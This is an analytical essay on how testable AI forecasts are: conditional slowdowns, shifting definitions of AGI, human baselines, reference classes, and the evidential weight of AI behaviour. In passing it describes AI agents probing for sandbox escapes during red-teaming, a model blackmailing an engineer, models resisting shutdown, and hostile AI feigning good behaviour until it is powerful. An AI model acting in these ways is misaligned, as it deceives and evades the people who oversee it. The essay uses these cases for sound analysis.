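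OpenAI's two pauses would be a poor excuse for a large miss. Even if they had stopped all its progress, they would have delayed it by only about a month, which might explain a milestone that arrived a month or two late, but not two years late. OpenAI also barred internet access when it resumed training, which could slow its work for longer, but someone could estimate that delay too. A fairer rule would extend the deadline by the estimated delay and keep the forecast in force. The forecaster should write down the rule in advance, since estimates of the delay will tend to grow as the deadline approaches.

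For their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is much easier to meet, because it allows for small or accidental delays. The forecasters also knew about the summer's pauses already, so they can't blame those pauses if the forecast fails. But people could still disagree about a future pause. If one company stopped training for six weeks to repair its security while its rivals continued, the stop would be deliberate, but the company wouldn't have intended to slow AI down. Whether six weeks at one company is "substantial" would also depend on how the forecasters count it.

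The forecasters are also trying to bring about the exception. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that their group had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published on 1 December, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. This is not dishonest, because people who expect a disaster ought to try to prevent it, but the November forecast can be scored only if governments and companies ignore the group's advice. That remains quite possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay to which Lifland was replying.

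One solution is to forecast what will happen in both cases. TheZvi partly does this. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised but "not shocked" to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and if companies or governments do slow it down, he expects the milestones to come later. He gives no dates for the second case. A forecaster who gives the event a 60 per cent chance without a slowdown and 15 per cent with one, and thinks that a slowdown has a 30 per cent chance of happening, can combine them:

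0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.465.

This forecast of 46.5 per cent can be scored whatever governments do. The AI Futures Project thinks the unhindered forecast is more informative than one that tries to account for every possible slowdown, which is probably true for someone deciding whether a slowdown is necessary. But a forecaster can publish both, and only the combined forecast can be scored without arguing about whether the condition was met.

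A forecaster could also choose a condition that an outsider can measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. In its example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses for research to make AI more capable from 64 per cent to 19 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

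With such audits, a forecaster could define a slowdown as three months in which the leading companies together use less than a chosen amount of computing power for capabilities research. The threshold would have to be an amount rather than just a share. If a company cut the share of its computing power used for this research from 64 to 19 per cent while its total grew 3.4-fold, it would be doing as much of the research as before.

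No such audit regime exists yet, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to show them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimating its pace of progress, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report as proprietary. METR may well be right that the pace had roughly doubled. But if Anthropic later slowed down, or claimed to, most people trying to judge whether the condition had been met would have to take someone else's word for it.

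### "Alone" and "without real understanding"

Sceptics use conditions too, often in a single word, such as "alone" in the prediction "Language models alone will never plan reliably." If a model plans reliably with the help of a program that checks its work, the sceptic can credit the program. If it succeeds without one, the sceptic can credit its new training method and say that it is no longer just a language model.

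The word "alone" can have a definite meaning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan or check their own plans "by themselves". They recommended pairing a model with separate software that verifies its proposals, so it was fairly clear that "by themselves" meant without such software.

Later that year, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1 solved nearly all of a standard set of block-stacking problems. They treated it as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and not as a refutation of their claim about language models. OpenAI had also presented o1 as a departure, so the classification was defensible. But someone who had bet against the original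 claim could fairly reply that o1 produced its plans without any outside verifier.

Whether "alone" is a sensible condition depends on the purpose of the claim. It matters to a researcher studying what a training method can achieve, but much less to someone worried about jobs or cyber attacks, because companies and attackers will give a model whatever tools help it. Proving a point about language models on their own therefore doesn't give a sceptic grounds for predicting what AI products will do. To make the claim testable, the sceptic should list the permitted tools and training methods before the test. An alarmed forecaster has to do the same, because success that depends on software tailored to one task is weak evidence of general ability.

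"Without real understanding" is harder to define. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in the language by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, so they can't show whether he understands Chinese. This isn't a defect in Searle's argument, which is about minds. But a sceptic who uses the idea to predict what machines will do needs the lack of understanding to have some observable effect. The claim predicts nothing if every failure counts as proof that a model doesn't understand and every success is dismissed as imitation.

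The sceptic can repair this by saying what imitation would fail at. A system that merely repeats familiar patterns should do much worse when someone changes the wording of a problem but keeps its logic. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested this. When they disguised the names of objects and actions in the block-stacking problems, o1's success rate fell to about half. A system that handled logic perfectly would have done equally well on both sets, so the drop supports the sceptic. But a system that relied only on familiar wording should have solved almost none of the disguised problems, so the result also counts against the strongest form of the imitation claim. If a later model solves both sets equally well, a sceptic who had accepted this test would have to give up the claim or find another consequence of not understanding.

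Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, has offered tests that need no such qualifier. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he recalls the tasks that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed in 2023 for a bet with Elon Musk. They include explaining the plot and the characters' motives in a film, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can verify. A judge would still have to decide what "competently" means, but could watch the machine cook without settling whether it was working alone or really understood the recipe.

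### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The condition in a warning is usually "unless we act". If people act and the disaster doesn't come, the person who gave the warning can say it worked and a sceptic can say there was never any danger, because the outcome fits both explanations.

The best-known example is the year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate anything that depended on the date. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing these programs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

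The fault was real. Engineers could test a claim about a particular system before the date arrived by setting the clock forward on a copy of the unrepaired program. Some faults escaped repair. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months, giving more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People continued to dispute the larger prediction that unrepaired programs would bring down power grids, banks and other essential services.

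Countries that prepared less provide evidence about that prediction. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious failures. In the table, "large danger" means that unrepaired computers would have caused widespread collapse, and "small danger" means that they would have caused scattered faults. The probabilities are illustrative, and the last column is for someone who began with even odds.

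| Quiet outcome in | If the danger was large | If it was small | Likelihood ratio | Probability of large danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-prepared country | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 48% |
| A poorly prepared country | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 23% |
| A poorly prepared country that others helped | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 42% |

When a country prepared well for the Y2K bug and had few computer failures, that is almost no evidence for or against the prediction of widespread failures. Few failures in a poorly prepared country are fairly strong evidence against it. But a country that did little itself could still benefit from the corrected software that manufacturers sold or sent everywhere, and some of these countries depended less on computers to begin with. A fair comparison would need places that used the same programs and relied on them just as much, but received no corrections. From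 the evidence, the danger seems to have been real but uneven, which justified repairing computers in hospitals and banks more clearly than replacing every office computer.

For AI, too, warnings about particular weaknesses are the easiest to check. The Straits Times reported that while OpenAI's training was paused, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. This resembles setting the clock forward. Because the agents found the flaws before the repair, nobody can later say the flaws never existed, although this doesn't establish that an agent would have used them to cause a catastrophe.

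Comparing companies with weaker and stronger safeguards could test some larger warnings. If criminals misuse the less protected models far more often than equally capable models with strong safeguards, the warning about misuse was sound. If the rates are the same after adjusting for the number of users, the safeguards probably prevented little. This comparison doesn't work for an AI takeover, because one company's failure would affect everyone. Some researchers argue that no test before a takeover could show whether the warning was right.

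A slowdown would still provide some evidence. Larsen and Dean predict that their cap would cause a delay of about a year, which implies that progress would slow noticeably once companies moved their computing power elsewhere. If auditors confirmed the move and progress continued at the old pace, the estimate would be wrong, and the forecasters could not credit the cap with a delay. A warning that names only "action" is much weaker, because forecasters could later credit almost any new law or safety team if the warning did not come true.

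### Ruling on the condition first

A simple test for all these claims is whether a third party could have judged whether the condition was met before anyone knew the outcome, because knowing the outcome affects that judgment. A forecaster will consider a six-week pause minor if the predicted event has just happened, but decisive if the deadline has just passed without it.

Some conditions count as met only if the predicted outcome occurs. A defender of the claim "If progress continues, we will have AGI by 2030" can treat the absence of AGI as proof that progress didn't continue. The claim "if a model really understood physics, it could design a bridge" has the same problem when the sceptic accepts only a well-designed bridge as evidence of understanding.

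| Condition | Could a third party rule first? | A wording that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Progress as fast as technically feasible | No, because nobody can observe the fastest feasible pace | No leading company halts its main training for more than 60 days in total |
| No substantial deliberate slowdown | In clear cases, such as an international pause | Audited computing power for capabilities research stays above a stated amount |
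| A language model alone | Yes, if both sides agree on what "alone" excludes | No search, no outside software, and a stated list of training methods |
| Without real understanding | No | Success falls by at least half on disguised versions of the same problems |
| Unless the world acts | Only if the warning names the action | Fewer than three of the five largest developers adopt the audited cap |

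Some of these wordings are crude. A company could halt training for 59 days, or continue training while cutting everything else that makes progress possible. A named judge could deal with such cases by publishing a ruling on the condition every three months, without waiting to see whether the forecast succeeds. If the judge had found no substantial slowdown by the end of 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher had appeared, Lifland and colleagues would have to accept that their November forecast had failed. But sceptics could not count the lack of such a researcher against the forecast if the judge had declared a slowdown in March.

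## Shifting definitions and comparison groups

The forecast "AI will match human intelligence by the end of 2026" doesn't specify which abilities count as intelligence or which humans to use for the comparison, so a judge can't rule on it even if she has ruled on every condition in advance. If the forecaster chooses the abilities and the comparison group only after seeing the result, he can make the forecast come out true or false. He can also change a forecast's probability after the fact by regrouping the past cases he used to calculate it.

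### GPT-6 Astra under six definitions of AGI

In 2023, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described AGI as software that passes tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well, according to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*. In March 2026 his test was the ability to create a $1 billion company, as Roytburg (2026) recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that this company could be a briefly viral app that soon "kind of dies away", and that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. When he declared on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, he gave no definition and didn't mention the $1 billion test.

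OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes a later post in which Brockman dated the AGI era to "this model, the last one, or the next one", a claim that no test of Astra could contradict.

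Other people had committed to a definition before Astra appeared, so their verdicts are easier to examine. Seven months earlier, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They assume that humans have general intelligence. Since no human can do everything, they don't require a machine to do so, and they don't require it to think as people do or surpass them. They look for the kind of evidence that people accept about one another, at three levels. As Erika Johnson summarises them for the University of California, the lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle requires gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that leading language models had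 already reached the lower two, so Astra would presumably qualify.

The consultancy Forrester also said that AGI had arrived. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and had predicted that AGI would come in four stages. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* places Astra at the lowest stage. But that stage requires effective work only "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system can reach it without the autonomy or breadth that Forrester's definition requires.

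ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the benchmark's puzzles, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus committed to a list of ten tasks in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten. Three days later he thought that Astra might meet one or two. A panel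 of judges will decide the bet, so both counts are only Marcus's estimates.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each, and scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. They don't appear to have published a score for Astra. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the well-educated-adult standard, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had to supervise GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but this is weak evidence about Astra, which is a newer model.

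| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of evidence people accept about one another, up to expert level | Yes, since earlier models already qualified | Chen and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Forrester's lowest stage | Yes, "barely competent" | Forrester, September 2026 |
| Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently | Not claimed | ARC Prize, 3 September 2026 |
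| Eight of ten listed tasks | No, one or two at most | Marcus, 6 September 2026 |
| A well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | No, but without a score | Halperin, 9 September 2026 |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Left to users | Brockman, 3 September 2026 |

These verdicts are compatible because they apply different definitions of AGI to the same model. Marcus could accept every score that Forrester cites and still deny that the model is AGI. A forecast of "AGI by the end of 2026" would have come true by February under Chen and colleagues' definition, but Marcus would still count it as false. Anyone who made that forecast without specifying a definition can now choose whichever one gives the result they prefer.

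The definition in the table's last row comes from OpenAI's charter, and what it requires can change even if nobody rewrites it. Suppose people earn $100 billion a year, and AI comes to outperform them at work worth $60 billion of that. AI then meets the definition. If competition among AI companies cuts the price of that work by 90 per cent, it is worth $6 billion, while all other work is still worth $40 billion. AI now outperforms people at 13 per cent of economically valuable work and no longer meets the definition, although its abilities have not changed. OpenAI could prevent this by valuing the work at the wages of a fixed year.

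### Definitions that moved towards AI and away from it

Sceptics and enthusiasts accuse each other of moving the goalposts, and both have real examples. Chess was commonly treated as a measure of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, was the main benchmark for decades, but when GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, this barely made the news. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives both cases and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people dismiss an ability as a mechanical trick once a machine has it.

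The definition of AGI has also moved towards the systems that companies can already build. Marcus cites a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had considered defining AGI as $100 billion in profits, and remarks that the iPhone reached AGI long ago by that standard. He also criticises the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in October 2023 that existing models were already general. Huang described AGI differently in 2023 and in March 2026, which shows that the meaning can change even when the same person is using the term.

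Some of these accusations get the order of events wrong. Marcus treats OpenAI's economic definition as a retreat from an earlier one, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which he dates to February 2023. But the economic definition was already in OpenAI's charter in 2018. Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write the well-educated-adult definition and then switching to the harder list from his bet, but the list is ten months older than the definition. A fairer complaint is that Marcus has put his name to two standards of very different difficulty and can cite either.

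Chen and colleagues wrote in their *Nature* commentary that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" amount to a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". That describes someone who drops each test as soon as a machine passes it well. But the commentary listed gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence seven months after AI systems had reached that standard in July 2025. The criteria may be sensible, but the leading models were never at risk of failing them.

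Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains the disagreement without assuming that anyone cheated. If AI's abilities had improved evenly, she argues, it would have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead its abilities are jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. She compares AGI to a cloud. From far away, people can point at it to show a direction, but today's systems are inside it, beyond some definitions and well short of others.

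Suppose, for example, that we score AI systems out of 100 on ten abilities, and that three people define AGI differently. Ann requires an average of 80, Ben requires at least 70 in every ability, and Cara requires at least 95 in half of them. When systems scored about 10 in every ability, all three agreed that AGI was far away. The table compares two later systems with the same average.

| System | Ann: average of 80 | Ben: 70 in every ability | Cara: 95 in half |
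|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in all ten abilities | AGI | AGI | Not AGI |
| 100 in eight abilities, 0 in two | AGI | Not AGI | AGI |

Real systems look more like the bottom row. Hendrycks and colleagues found critical deficits in storing long-term memories, and Forrester concedes that what Astra learns "dies with the run". A system that stored no memories could score at most 90 per cent on the Hendrycks scale, however good it was at mathematics.

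Toner would drop the term AGI and name the milestone that matters for the argument, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. That seems right for anyone forecasting a sudden change, since those two milestones would have different consequences and could come years apart. Forecasters would still have to set a threshold and choose a judge for each, as they would for AGI, but people using the same term would be less likely to picture different events.

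### Which humans?

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, the AI evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson responded to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Different answers to these questions can reverse a verdict even when everyone accepts the test and the score.

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has several human baselines. David Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, gave the questions to people who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field, and to skilled people from other fields who could search the web for as long as they liked. The specialists answered 65 per cent correctly, or 74 per cent excluding mistakes they later recognised. The non-specialists answered 34 per cent correctly, and GPT-4 answered 39 per cent correctly.

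The table also includes a team of three specialists. If each has a 65 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right with probability 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or about 72 per cent. Real specialists tend to get the same questions wrong, which would lower that figure, but they could also discuss their answers, which might raise it.

| Comparison group | Score | GPT-4 (39%) | A model scoring 70% |
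|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-specialists with web search | 34% | Better | Better |
| One specialist | 65% | Worse | Better |
| Three specialists voting (calculated) | 72% | Worse | Worse |
| One specialist without recognisable slips | 74% | Worse | Worse |

It is therefore true both that GPT-4 was already "better than humans" at this test in 2023 and that a model scoring 70 per cent is still worse than a careful specialist. An employer replacing one specialist might reasonably use 65 per cent as the threshold, while a government asking whether AI could outdo a weapons laboratory should compare it with a team that has equipment and time. If someone announces that AI has passed the human level without specifying which humans, each reader can assume a different comparison group.

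ARC-AGI-3's human baseline is more carefully defined, but it also depends on choices about whom to test and how to calculate the baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it used the median number of actions among the players who finished. Astra, using OpenAI's context-management features, needed fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels.

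Leaving out the players who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. Suppose ten people try a level and six finish, in 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The median finisher takes 35. If we count the four who gave up as slower than the rest, the median for all ten is 55. An AI that takes 45 actions is therefore less efficient than the typical finisher but more efficient than the typical player. ARC Prize counts only finishers, so its comparison, if anything, understates Astra's result against the general public. Astra's result would probably look less impressive against the fastest player on each level.

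The meaning of "efficiently" matters too. Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, but its run cost about $17,000. At the rate ARC Prize paid its testers, that would have bought roughly a thousand attempts by people, far more than the number of games in the test. ARC Prize has a good reason to measure actions, because it wants to know how much experience a system needs to learn, but a company choosing between Astra and a person would compare their costs in dollars.

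The bet between Marcus and Brundage combines several comparison groups in one list. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert and four as at the limit of the most proficient humans. Eight successes must therefore include at least two from the hardest group, so hardly any human would pass. This makes the list a poor test of whether AI matches a typical adult, though the bet isn't unfair, since both men agreed to it. Roytburg's article confuses the comparison groups when it presents an Oscar-calibre screenplay as something a well-educated adult can write.

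### Choosing the reference class

The same freedom affects the probabilities in forecasts of catastrophe. Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Nobody agrees on which cases are similar to AI, a set called the reference class. Forecasters could compare AI with earlier new technologies, or with rivals more capable than those they faced, since AI might become such a rival to us. They could also compare predictions that AI will kill everyone with the many earlier predictions that the world would end.

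To turn a class into a probability, a forecaster can use Laplace's rule of succession:

base rate = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2),

where n is the number of cases and s is the number that ended in the event. The added 1 and 2 prevent a short record without disasters from giving a probability of exactly zero. In the table, the event is the extinction of the humans concerned. The 24 technologies come from a well-known list by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, and the number of doomsday predictions is illustrative.

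| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as writing and electricity | 24 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Other kinds of human alive as *Homo sapiens* spread | 4 | 4 | 83% |

The highest figure is nearly 170 times the lowest, and none of that difference comes from evidence about AI systems. Each class also has weaknesses. The technologies include writing, which nobody expected to form its own plans. The four other kinds of human (Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small-bodied people of Flores and Luzon) may have died out partly because of the climate, and some of them interbred with our ancestors. Small classes also inflate the estimate. If a forecaster narrows the technologies to nuclear weapons and engineered viruses because people feared those two might end humanity, the rate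 jumps from 3.8 to 25 per cent, although the class still contains no extinctions. With so few cases, the estimate depends mostly on the rule's starting point of 50 per cent.

A forecaster can reasonably choose any of these classes, provided she says which one and why. But if she changes the comparison after the result is in, she can keep her original probability whatever happens. A sceptic who grouped AI with electricity might see an AI system cause a disaster unlike any that electricity caused, then move AI to industrial accidents, which lead to better regulation and have never ended humanity. An alarmed forecaster who grouped AI with rival species might respond to twenty years without a disaster by pointing out that Neanderthals took thousands of years to disappear.

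Someone who is unsure which class AI belongs to can divide her confidence among several before the evidence arrives. She might give 90 per cent weight to the technologies and 10 per cent to the rival humans, which makes her probability of extinction 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 83, or about 12 per cent. She then names an observation that should help separate the classes, such as AI systems repeatedly resisting shutdown in ordinary use within five years. She thinks this is 20 per cent likely if AI behaves like earlier technologies and 60 per cent likely if it behaves like a rival. If it happens, the weight on the rival class rises to 25 per cent and her probability of extinction to about 24 per cent. If it doesn't, the weight falls to about 5 per cent and her probability to about 8 per cent. She changes the weights after seeing the result, but the rule she uses could have raised or lowered her estimate.

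### When a change is legitimate

Banning changes to definitions would be a mistake, because people sometimes learn things that justify a change. Deep Blue won at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. People learned from this that chess requires less general intelligence than they had supposed, which was a good reason to drop it as a test.

Lakatos offered a way to tell such learning from excuses. In a 1970 essay, he described science as a contest between research programmes. Each has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He thought it normal to protect the core for a while, and judged programmes by what the adjustments achieved. A change is theoretically progressive if it leads to predictions of new facts, and empirically progressive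 if at least some of those predictions succeed. A programme degenerates when its supporters only patch it to fit results they already have.

Lakatos imagined an astronomer whose planet strays from its predicted path. The astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it, then that a cloud of dust is hiding the unseen planet, then that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite sent to find the cloud. Each proposal can be tested, but none is confirmed. The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses were both theoretically progressive, because each predicted where astronomers would find a new planet, but only Neptune turned out to exist.

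A post by Longmire, which LessWrong rejected for relying on a language model, applies Lakatos's ideas to AGI and concludes that definitions of AGI keep shrinking to fit current systems. The evidence is selective, since the definitions expanded in the cases of chess and the Turing test. Longmire fairly demands that sceptics also say what would change their minds, and lists some possible answers. But the post counted low scores on ARC-AGI-2 as proof that imitation levels off on truly novel tasks. A few months later, Astra succeeded on a newer set of unfamiliar puzzles, which is evidence against that claim.

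The ARC-AGI series is a good test of Lakatos's distinction, because its makers have replaced the target twice. François Chollet published the original puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on them in December 2024, and 88 per cent with far more computing power. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with more complex puzzles in a similar format. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as the rules.

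ARC Prize made a risky prediction when it replaced its earlier tests, so the replacements were not just a series of excuses, though they may look like one. If the earlier scores reflected a general ability to learn, models should have done about as well as people on the games. ARC Prize predicted that they would do much worse, and they did. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, while people could solve every game. A sceptic who had responded to o3's result only by saying that grid puzzles were never a test of real intelligence would not have made any prediction.

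Before the launch, ARC Prize also predicted that an AI that solved the games would still need many more actions than a person. Astra needed fewer, as ARC Prize reported in its own analysis. ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI, but it had already stated at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The drawback of this policy is that a high score can't establish a claim of AGI, although a low score counts against one because ARC Prize believes that a true AGI should be able to solve the games with its standard software.

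Discussing o3's result, Chollet suggested an endpoint for the series. He wrote that AGI will be here once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applied much the same test to Astra when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. As with the black swan, a single such task shows that AGI hasn't arrived, but no number of failed attempts to create one can show that it has. The criterion also lets designers build the test around a model's weaknesses. If they built one around human weaknesses instead, they could find plenty of tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people.

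A limit on the search would solve the first of these problems. For example, ARC Prize could give three independent teams a year and a fixed budget to produce a task that at least 80 of 100 randomly chosen adults can do but that no public model can do more than 20% of the time. If all three teams failed, the criterion would count as met. The result would depend on the budget and the percentages, but critics could argue about those before the year began.

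ARC Prize is considering a different kind of test for its next benchmark, such as one of open-ended innovation or of AI that improves itself. These may be the most useful things to measure now, but a low score would no longer show that a task is easy for people and hard for AI, because few ordinary people can invent something important and hardly any can improve an AI system. The comparison group would change from the general public to inventors and AI researchers, and a model could fall short of them while matching almost everyone else.

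## Claims that count both good and bad behaviour as support

Precise definitions don't make a claim testable if it concerns what an AI would do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. Suppose someone believes that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was powerful enough to defeat humanity. If today's models behave well, the believer can say that a dangerous AI would do the same. If a model blackmails an engineer, the believer can say that it has revealed its real aims. Either way, the believer is at least as worried as before.

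This reasoning is partly sound, because bad behaviour is strong evidence of danger while good behaviour may be only weak evidence of safety. The mistake is to count good behaviour as evidence of danger too.

### What the likelihoods allow

The table gives illustrative chances that a model will behave well throughout a long test. The last two columns show each chance divided by the corresponding chance for a safe model.

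| Hypothesis | Behaves well | Misbehaves | Ratio if it behaves well | Ratio if it misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with occasional faults | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile and careless | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 5 |
| Hostile and perfectly patient | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 0 |

Someone might think a model has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile and careless and an 80 per cent chance of being safe. She should lower the first figure to about 19 per cent if the model behaves well and raise it to about 56 per cent if it misbehaves. The rise is much larger than the fall, but this is fair because she expects good behaviour 96 per cent of the time, so her average probability after the test is still 20 per cent.

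The first two numbers in each row add up to 1, so a hypothesis that makes good behaviour more likely than its rival does must make bad behaviour less likely. The two observations therefore can't both support it against that rival. Good behaviour slightly favours the hypothesis that the model is perfectly patient over the hypothesis that it is safe, because even a safe model occasionally slips, but a single lapse rules out perfect patience. Anyone who cites passed tests as a sign of patience and failed tests as a sign of hostility has switched from one row's hypothesis to another's.

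She can believe in both kinds of hostile model if she says how likely each is. If she thinks a hostile model is equally likely to be careless or patient, its overall chance of behaving well is 0.95. That is below the 0.98 for a model that isn't hostile, so a passed test should still reassure her slightly.

How often models misbehave also matters more than whether any of them ever has. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with AI a day, and a model goes badly wrong in one conversation in a million if it is safe and one in 100,000 if it is hostile. Safe models would then produce about 100 alarming conversations a day, and hostile ones about 1,000. Newspapers could report a new one every day in either case, so a collection of striking examples is poor evidence unless somebody also counts the conversations that went well.

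### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen accused people who fear that AI will kill everyone of holding an unfalsifiable and unscientific position. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023) called the essay a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He thought his opponents' main answer was that nobody could prove it wouldn't happen. He also compared them to an apocalypse cult and questioned their motives, but neither point bears on whether they are right.

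Barnett's 2024 criticism of MIRI was narrower. He accepted that AI more capable than people was possible and could be dangerous. He objected to the confidence of researchers who seemed to think that, without a global pause, extinction this century was more than 80 per cent likely. His own estimate was below 20 per cent. He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to justify such confidence should be able to predict something unusual before the catastrophe.

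In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), the fullest statement of their case, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training shapes what an AI does without giving developers control over what it wants. Evolution gave our ancestors drives that led them to pass on their genes, but those drives stopped doing so reliably once people invented contraception. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire strange drives that lead to helpful behaviour only under familiar conditions. If it became much more capable than people, they argue, it would pursue those drives in ways that killed everyone.

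Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, replied that November. They argued that a theory of how training works should predict something about the models that companies already train, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it only makes predictions about future superintelligence. They didn't ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this evidence because a model might merely be playing a friendly role. Barnett and colleagues compare that to suspecting a colleague's home-made cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

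The analogy of the colleague who brings cookies shows that a sinister explanation doesn't become likely just because it fits the facts. But we trust the colleague mainly because we know a great deal about people. Suppose one in ten million colleagues is a poisoner. Poisoners and generous people both hand out cookies, so the cookies barely change those odds, and we are reassured because the odds were low to begin with. If we had independent reasons to suspect the colleague, the cookies wouldn't reassure us much. Nobody has a record of AI systems able to overpower humanity that compares with our experience of people.

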